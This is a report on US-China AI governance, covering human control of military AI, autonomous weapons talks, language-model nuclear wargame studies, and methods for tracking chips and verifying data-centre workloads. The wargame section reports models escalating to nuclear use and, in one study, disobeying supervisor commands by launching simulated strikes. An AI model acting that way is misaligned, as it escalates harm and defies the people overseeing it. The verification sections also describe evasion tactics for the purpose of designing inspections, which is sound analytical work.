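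The three versions would treat a strike on one truck differently. The strike is a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part. It is probably not a major operation, so under the other two the navy could let AI handle all five stages. Being "involved" is also a weaker condition than being in control, since an officer who approves a month-long air campaign on its first morning is involved in everything that follows.

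The Chinese account is less specific. According to Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions. Frudd (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Without a joint text, each government can decide what it promised. American policy is meanwhile moving towards more autonomy. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly that aim to preserve human judgement in military AI have not passed.

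### Talks on autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, states have met in Geneva to discuss conventional weapons that choose their own targets. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

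The agreement leaves much unresolved. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a military network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that hits it may change from one attack to the next. This makes it hard to say in advance where the weapon system ends. States also disagree about what a person has to do. Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States sought flexibility on the wording about human judgement (Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

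The text affirms that compliance with the laws of war requires human control and judgement. However, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that changes by Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea were opposed (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). The parties to the 1980 convention then met in Geneva and on 21 November gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group may recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous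 weapons regulation* (2026), but the parties have not committed to one. Some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the forum works by consensus, so any country can block a treaty there. The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. That treaty might stigmatise some weapons, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

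### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested what language models do when they play national leaders. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most widely reported experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in invented crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for 21 games in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

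In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield. AI Frontiers paraphrases the result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but 95% is the share of games, which lasted 329 turns in total. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, although models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

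Earlier studies had similar results. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tended to escalate, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. In a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, some of the 12 models disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

Payne's result is weak evidence of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. No humans played the same games, so there is no human baseline, and some scenarios might push human players towards escalation too. The models faced no real consequences for their choices, which may also reflect the strategy books and thrillers in their training data or the wording of the researcher's instructions. The sample of 21 games is also small. Even if one treats the games as independent, the true rate for games of this kind could be anywhere from about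 76% to nearly 100%.

The experiment is more useful as a test of AI advisers. It suggests that a model's ordinary safety training doesn't reliably make it cautious in a crisis, and that a model that is calm in one test may behave differently under a deadline. Both findings matter for the recommendation stage, which the Lima statement does not cover. But they don't show that a president would follow the advice. A better test would give officers the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, vary the time they have, and measure how often they reject bad recommendations.

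### Why a rival cannot easily check

The control screen for a missile battery could require an officer to press "approve" before a launch, or it could launch the missile after 30 seconds unless the officer presses "cancel". Both versions use the same radar, missile and officer, and a technician could switch between them by changing a setting. An inspector who saw the first version in peacetime would therefore have no assurance that it would still be in place on the first day of a war. The second version might also satisfy the Shenzhen understanding, since a human is arguably involved.

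No instrument can measure whether an officer is thinking about a decision, but inspectors could use one to check missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Human approval can also become a formality without any change to the software. An officer who receives 60 recommendations an hour has one minute for each, and if the last few hundred were correct, the officer will probably stop looking closely. A military could detect this among its own officers by recording how long they take to decide and how often they reject a recommendation. Few armed forces would share those records with a rival, and the rival would have to trust that they were accurate.

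A rival can learn a little about human control of a weapon by observing it from outside. If a battery in an exercise fires within a second of detecting a target, no person made that choice. A slower response doesn't prove that a person did, because a programmer can add a delay. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that even after real attacks, public information does not always establish how far humans took part. Traceability, which the September text no longer mentions, would at least help investigators reconstruct such cases.

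### Self-interest and the pressure to be fast

A pledge that nobody can check may still hold if each side wants to keep it. AI Frontiers argues that this is true of nuclear launch decisions. Political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders have even less reason to share power with a machine, and China's rules reserve nuclear launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi himself. Militaries also have no data from past nuclear wars to train such a system on, and an enemy might fool it with false inputs. On this view, the Lima statement was easy to make because neither president would have delegated the decision anyway. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, values the statement more highly, as a precedent for agreement between rivals who distrust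 each other.

The argument is persuasive for nuclear launch, but less so for weapons that must react in seconds. Let L be the loss a commander expects from waiting for a human decision, e the chance that the machine makes a mistake a human would have caught, and C the cost of that mistake. Automation is attractive when

L > e × C

If waiting for an officer raises the chance that an incoming missile sinks a $2 billion warship from 5% to 25%, the expected loss from waiting is $400 million. If one automatic launch in 1,000 hits a $500 million friendly aircraft that an officer would have spared, the expected loss from automatic firing is only $500,000 per launch. The captain will let the machine fire, and navies have given some close-range defensive guns an automatic mode for decades. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill tens of millions of people, so even a tiny chance of error is too much.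 A state with missile submarines that would survive a first strike also loses little by waiting.

How much a military loses by waiting for human approval to fire depends on its enemy. If one side lets its machines fire without approval, the other loses more by waiting and has a reason to do the same. Suspicion alone may be enough, since neither side can check whether the other requires approval. A promise to keep humans involved in conventional attacks is therefore likely to weaken during a war, when it would matter most.

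Nuclear decisions are safer but still at risk. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. Suppose a warning comes 20 minutes before impact, officers need four minutes to confirm it, and an order takes three minutes to reach the missiles. The leader then has 13 minutes to decide. With eight minutes' warning, the leader has only one. If AI could confirm the attack in one minute instead of four, the leader would have four minutes to decide, but would be relying on software for the judgement that Petrov made in 1983. A government could therefore honour the Lima statement and still have less human control than before.

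The pressure is greatest for a state with only a few missiles, all in known locations, since it could lose all of them by waiting. It can reduce the pressure without any agreement by hiding its missiles or moving them to submarines. But AI that is good at finding hidden launchers, like the navy's in the example above, would bring the pressure back, and neither the Lima statement nor the Shenzhen understanding restricts such AI.

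## Counting and locating AI chips and data centres

Outsiders can count the chips used to train advanced AI. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make these chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need.

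Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips that states declare, bringing every newly made chip under the same monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that the proposals focus most on declared chips. Checks on these chips achieve little if a state has an undeclared stock elsewhere. Verifying what the declared chips compute is a separate problem.

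Inspectors could look for data centres instead of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips, because developers can train one model across several buildings and a secret building may be hard to find. Chips are made in a handful of known factories, so tracking could begin there.

### From the factory to the rack

| Stage | Check | Whose consent it needs | How to evade it |
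|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Compare production records with wafers, memory and finished chips | The country with the factory | Report too many defective chips |
| Sale and export | Register serial numbers and buyers; compare customs and payment records | Sellers, for the register; nobody, for most trade data | Shell companies, false labels |
| Delivery | Measure how quickly the chip answers a distant server | The chip's designer and its owner | Extract the chip's secret key |
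| Operation | Count chips, seal racks, install cameras | The host country | Move chips before a visit |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite and heat images, power records, informants | Nobody, for satellites; often a utility, for power records | Small or underground sites |

Chips are hard to count at the factory because a plant can understate its yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. If a plant makes a million chips, of which half work, and reports that only 40% do, it can divert 100,000 working chips while its records still add up. Memory purchases provide a cross-check. Each Nvidia H100 chip has five working stacks of memory, so 100,000 missing H100s would also leave half a million purchased stacks unaccounted for.

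Governments can compare trade records for signs of chip smuggling without anyone's permission. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. However, two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, so the gap is a lead for investigators rather than proof.

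A trusted server can check a delivered chip's location by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a buyer has permission to use a chip in Kuala Lumpur but has sent it to Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away. A server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a random number, which the chip must sign with its secret key and return. The round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 25 milliseconds, while a chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer in one or two. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Nvidia's own location software also measures network delay instead of using GPS.

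A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can put it in a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur, which will then answer location checks in the chip's place. Current chips aren't protected well enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this, according to the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2026. A missing answer is also ambiguous, because the chip may have broken down or may be running on a network with no outside connection.

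In the data centre, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the declared chips has gone missing and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a site declares 30,000 chips and 1,000 are missing, a random check of 100 has about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to about 28%, and inspectors would need to check about 900 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that inspectors can recognise a dummy or a substituted older chip. Between visits, seals would show whether anyone had opened a rack, and cameras would show whether anyone had carried out a server.

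### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some of these checks for chips it exports. The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would have given the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a softer bill without compulsory tracking technology or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

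*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June for the annual defence bill, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to act. The department could accept periodic on-site audits, statements from trusted American operators that all their chips are accounted for, location pings, or other methods it finds convincing. It would be allowed, but not required, to keep a register of exported chips with the location and user of each. The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

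Nvidia seems to have believed all along that chip tracking was feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled that its staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). This is one politician's memory of private talks, but Nvidia's later actions support it. On 30 November the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is probably at most one or two per cent of the AI chips in use.

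Eastland reported on 4 December that the last congressional leader whose approval the measure needed had agreed to put it in the defence bill (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress has not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, because a thousand H100s fit into 125 servers, which one large lorry could carry away overnight. Rehman also wants the register to be compulsory, because its records could later help to verify a treaty. Those records would cover US exports but not chips inside the United States, so a mutual agreement would need a second register that China could check.

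### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Analysts can look for data centres in satellite images without needing permission, and can recognise them mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve far bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive appearance.

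Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites with at least about 10,000 H100s can be reliably detected if nobody is trying to hide them. This estimate depends on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. Detection is much harder if the owner hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

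Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are more hopeful about infrared images, since computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. They concede that an owner could build underground and pump the heat into a lake. They also say that a state can monitor power use on its own, if necessary by stealing data from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think that power monitoring requires the electricity company's help, and that an owner could defeat it by generating power on site. Even with full power records, an analyst looking for a steady load of 10 megawatts would also find smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States.

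Informants can reveal things that sensors don't detect. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30% of any fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on it. The reward might well tempt a clerk at a trading company in Singapore, but an engineer at a secret Chinese site would risk prison by informing, and the state could cut off contact with outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with staff, but those require the host's consent, as do inspections and surveillance flights.

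These methods differ in how ready they are. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Location checks need better protection against tampering to stop a hostile state from faking them, and most of the methods in their 2024 report need years of research. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a method still works as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They find that tracking new chips and controlling declared ones would remain workable, while the search for hidden sites would fail first. Their analysis does not cover law, cost, sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

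### What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires

The size of a hidden site matters because it determines how long a forbidden training run would take. If the run needs C operations and each chip performs r operations a second, then

chip-days = C ÷ (r × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reference level in the South Korean rules, therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days would need 29,000 chips and, at 1.4 kilowatts each, about 40 megawatts. A hidden stock of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

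The speed is about 40% of the H100's advertised maximum for 16-bit arithmetic, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 1.4 kilowatts include each chip's share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kilowatt, which would lower the total to 29 megawatts. The calculation also assumes that no chips fail, that the network is fast, and that the developer needs no trial runs.

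Newer chips change the result substantially. The second row below assumes that an Nvidia Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and uses 2 kilowatts. The last row assumes a hypothetical chip that is ten times as fast as an H100 and uses 3 kilowatts.

| Chip | FLOP per second in practice | Chips for a 100-day run | Power | Time with 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 7.9 years |
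| Blackwell | 10¹⁵ | 11,600 | 23 MW | 3.2 years |
| Hypothetical | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,900 | 9 MW | 9.5 months |

With the hypothetical chip, the whole 100-day run would need less than 10 megawatts, the level below which satellites become unreliable. A developer willing to take longer could cheat without that chip. A site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, could finish the run in about 290 days, and a concealed site with 100,000 could do it in 29. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A lower limit is even harder to enforce, because 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in one of the eight proposals, within a month.

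### Smuggled chips and chips without a known owner

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen sharply. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents documented in indictments and investigative reporting by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same performance as one H100. Since much smuggling goes unnoticed, Epoch AI puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with 90% confidence. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

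In one well-connected cluster, 660,000 H100-equivalents could finish the 10²⁶-FLOP training run in less than five days, but the smuggled chips belong to many buyers and differ in type. The H100-equivalent also overstates what some of them can do, because it compares only peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, and not memory or networking.

Chips smuggled into China in breach of American law need not be hidden from a treaty's inspectors, since China could declare them and let the inspectors count them. American smuggling prosecutions could discourage this if buyers feared that a declaration would expose their suppliers. An amnesty for chips declared at the start of a treaty might therefore help verification more than a few more prosecutions would.

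The best public starting point for estimating how many AI chips could be hidden is a count of chips by owner. When Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Another 1.1 million were in China without a named owner, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

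The bound is loose because a small error in the total can be as large as the whole unexplained remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an error in how it had counted chips owned by the software company Oracle, and removed about a million H100-equivalents. That was only 5% of its total but as large as the remainder. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the world's stock to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

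### Lessons from START and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces. Under New START, each missile had a unique identifier, and the two governments exchanged data twice a year and could each make up to 18 inspections annually. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing. The host then had to stop moving missiles and let the inspectors count the warheads on one missile, though it could cover the warheads to protect their design. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

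An AI agreement could borrow nearly all of this, including the short notice that Rehman says the American bill lacks. Monitoring what leaves a factory would be harder for chips than for missiles. Under the first START treaty, American monitors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk only had to check vehicles large enough to hold a missile, but a worker could carry an AI chip out of a plant in a coat pocket. New START also dealt with hundreds of missiles on each side, while there are millions of AI chips, which companies buy, repair and scrap every day.

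The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a closer parallel for commercial chips and data centres, because it monitors civilian nuclear plants. Its inspectors audit the plants' accounts, seal containers, install cameras and make surprise visits. The agency also uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. It treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount of concern, which is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. A fixed figure for chips would go out of date, because developers need fewer chips for the same result as algorithms improve. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant and find uranium particles months after the rest was removed, but chips leave no such trace when they are taken out of a building.

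The political difference is probably more important. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian plants to open. AI inspections would mainly cover the United States and China, so their position would be more like that of the states without nuclear weapons, which cannot choose what to open. START is a better precedent for reciprocal inspections, but it was fragile. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in February 2026.

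### Where a count would fall short

Nobody registered the location of most existing AI chips when they were sold, so an agreement would have to begin with declarations that others could not fully check. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, within two years a register of all new chips, started today, would cover more than 80% of the computing power ever sold. But the unregistered chips could still carry out the same runs as before, until they wore out. A late register is therefore better for showing that no rival is secretly ahead than for enforcing a fixed limit.

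A register of American exports also misses chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that restrictions on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of large-scale production there, and that weaker software makes Chinese chips harder to use. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. This limits how many chips the register misses for now, but American sales bans give Chinese firms a reason to catch up. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could hide a factory for frontier chips today. The more plausible loophole is that the operator of a known Chinese plant misstates its yield. Inspectors could check for that only with Beijing's consent, and Beijing would presumably ask for equal access to plants in the United States and to TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

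Spreading training across several sites is especially effective at evading satellite detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. In the example above, six such sites would provide the 29,000 H100s, and each would draw about 7 megawatts. Slow connections between sites would waste some capacity, but even if they wasted half, twelve sites could finish the run in 100 days. A chip register would show that 30,000 chips were missing however many buildings they were in, which is a strong argument for tracking chips rather than buildings.

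Each side would most want to inspect the other's military data centres. Secrecy does not always prevent inspection, since START inspectors entered missile bases and counted warheads under covers. At a military data centre, a host could hide the screens and let inspectors count racks and measure the power supply from outside. But this would reveal the size of a secret programme, and location pings would not work on a military network kept off the internet. Governments might therefore insist on an exemption. IAEA rules offer a precedent, since they let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel naval reactors. An exemption for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover less than 0.05% of a world stock of more than 20 million, yet it would be enough to finish the 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than ten months.

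## Checking what declared computers are running

Suppose the United States and China agree that data centres may serve customers only with models on a joint register, and that nobody may start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without giving notice. A Chinese company declares a site with 100,000 H100s and says it uses them only to answer customers' questions. American inspectors count the chips and find the right number. But the same chips could be training an unregistered model, and inspectors walking past the racks would see no difference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power measurements would reliably distinguish training from answering questions if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors.

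Workload verification means checking what a declared set of chips is computing. Inspectors could do this easily if they could read everything on the machines, but no company would let a rival government copy its model weights or read its customers' messages, and some of the racks might be doing military work. Choosing who supplies the monitoring equipment is also difficult, because the company would fear that the inspectors' monitors were copying its weights, and the inspectors would have little reason to believe readings from the company's own monitors.

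Existing rules in the United States, China and the European Union rely partly on developers' own reports, which the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says are no substitute for outside checks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes a compromise in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check without access to the weights, training data or customer data. For example, the claims could be that every answer came from a registered model and that no large training run took place.

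### From a customer's question to a verdict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) as a working draft to invite corrections. The paper describes a design in enough detail to follow a single request through it. Suppose the request is a customer's question about a rental contract.

1. The question arrives through a fibre-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. Guards, cameras and radio sensors watch for any other connection to the outside.
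2. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light in the cable to a small American device. The device computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Changing one comma in the answer would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the answer.
3. The device sends the inspectors only the fingerprint. Another splitter gives the company a copy of this message, so the company can compute the fingerprint itself and confirm that no secrets went out with it.
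4. The company stores the question and answer, and records in a manifest which model it used, on which chips and when.
5. Some weeks later, the inspectors choose fingerprints at random, including this one. The company must bring the matching data into a closed room at the site, which both sides guard.
6. Each side has its own computers in the room. They check the data against the fingerprint, run the declared model on the question again and compare the new answer with the old one. They also check that the model is on the register.
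7. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a verdict. The question, the answer and the weights stay at the site.

The fingerprint commits the company to one version of events before it knows what the inspectors will check. A company that had used an unregistered model could write a false manifest, but the registered model would then probably give a different answer in the closed room.

To allow checks on a training run, the operator would save copies of the weights at intervals, and the checkers would repeat the work between two copies. This takes much more computing than repeating a customer's question. Repeating one minute of a run on 30,000 chips would occupy 100 chips for five hours, even if the work divided up perfectly, so inspectors could recheck only short stretches.

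### Equipment that neither side has to trust

A single sealed device that both governments trusted would be simpler, but engineers may not be able to build one. Cankaya says that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades working on electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a circuit that an inspector might notice.

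In Cankaya's design, the two sides therefore share only splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, not chips. Inspectors can examine these shared parts for tampering because they contain no programmable logic. Each side uses its own computers for everything else and compares their output with the other side's.

His closed room is inside the company's own site, so confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. One neutral centre could serve many sites, but each company would have to send its most valuable data to a place it does not control. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that all parties trust "a tall order".

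Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the guarded room. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Cankaya is more cautious and treats such proofs as a fallback to adopt if they mature enough for large AI workloads.

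### A design for fingerprinting all traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the recording device. The device would sit where a data centre's cables connect to the outside world and fingerprint the traffic. An operator could hide signals in the labels and timing of network messages, which don't affect their content, so the device would also replace the labels with random numbers and release messages on a fixed schedule.

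If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide signals in them too. To prevent this, each side's machine commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. Neither side can steer the result, and both can check through splitters that the device used it.

The inspectors might also try to steal secrets. If each fingerprint covered only a few words, they could fingerprint millions of likely phrases and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues propose preventing this by fingerprinting longer stretches, such as a hundred messages at a time.

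The paper's cost estimate is based on 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens, or fragments of words, every second. The site would then send out about 40 gigabytes a second, and the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, which the paper estimates is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The figure is deliberately high because it assumes that the site sends each token in its own bulky message.

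The team has simulated the device in Python but has not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic from the imagined site. This gap is less serious than it looks because others have built the main parts separately. Engineers have cleaned network traffic at more than 100 gigabits a second, and Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, uses dozens of similar recording devices to timestamp trades precisely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

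The design does not cover recomputation, deciding whether a workload is legal, or physically sealing the building. It also does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre. The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so small differences in the order of calculation can change an answer when the checkers repeat it. If the checkers tolerate such differences, an operator can hide information in them. In the worst case considered, with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, this leak could carry an entire one-terabyte model out in less than three days.

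The remedy is software that gives exactly the same answer every time. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Companies may adopt the software without a treaty because they have their own reasons to want repeatable results, such as finding bugs.

### How many segments to recheck

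The formula for random checks on missing chips also works for recorded work. Suppose the record is divided into short segments and inspectors recheck n of them at random. If a share f of all segments break the rule, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, or about 95% with f = 1% and n = 300. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than n, so a large site needs no more rechecks than a modest one.

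| Share of segments that break the rule | Rechecks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

In the example, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 2.9 million of the 36.5 million chip-days the site has in a year, or about 8%. If each segment represented the same amount of computing, fewer than 40 random rechecks would have a 95% chance of sampling at least part of the secret run.

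Random rechecks are much worse at finding a few dangerous answers. Suppose someone at the site used a forbidden model to write 1,000 answers a day about making a pathogen, each 1,000 tokens long. If the site produced as many tokens as Cankaya and colleagues assume, about one in 17 million of the day's tokens would come from these answers, and inspectors would need roughly 50 million rechecks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Random rechecks are therefore better suited to verifying limits on training than bans on particular uses.

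The formula also depends on complete records. If the forbidden work leaves no record, f is zero among the recorded segments, and rechecking them will never find it. Fingerprints of outside traffic are incomplete records, because chips could train a model for months and send almost nothing out. Inspectors would therefore also need compute accounting, Scher and Thiergart's term for adding up the chip-hours that the verified work required and comparing them with the hours available. If 3% of the hours at the example site remained unexplained, they would equal the full-time work of 3,000 H100s, enough to finish the forbidden run in about two years and eight months.

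Inspectors must choose the segments at random, and only after the operator has committed to the fingerprints. An operator that could predict their choices would keep violations out of those segments.

Finally, recomputation has to be reliable. If it recognises a violation only with probability q, the chance of detection becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q × f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, n = 300 and q = 50%, the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 78%. False alarms may be harder for diplomats to handle than missed cheating. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to reproduce because of a technical fault, inspectors who rechecked 300 segments a day would see a false alarm about one day in four. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every fault as cheating and would deter nobody if they accepted every excuse. He thinks the parties should measure typical faults in advance and agree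 on steps for investigating a mismatch. He leaves open what those steps should be, which is partly a political question.

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. A government that wants to hide its cheating should hold back when

chance of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

Cankaya uses this argument to defend random rechecks, and it is sound for ordinary violations. It is weaker if a government believes that one secret model would bring a decisive advantage, because the government might then be willing to risk exposure. Inspectors also find violations only after they occur, so the government might hope to finish the model before it is caught.

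### Functions inside the chip and limits on network speed

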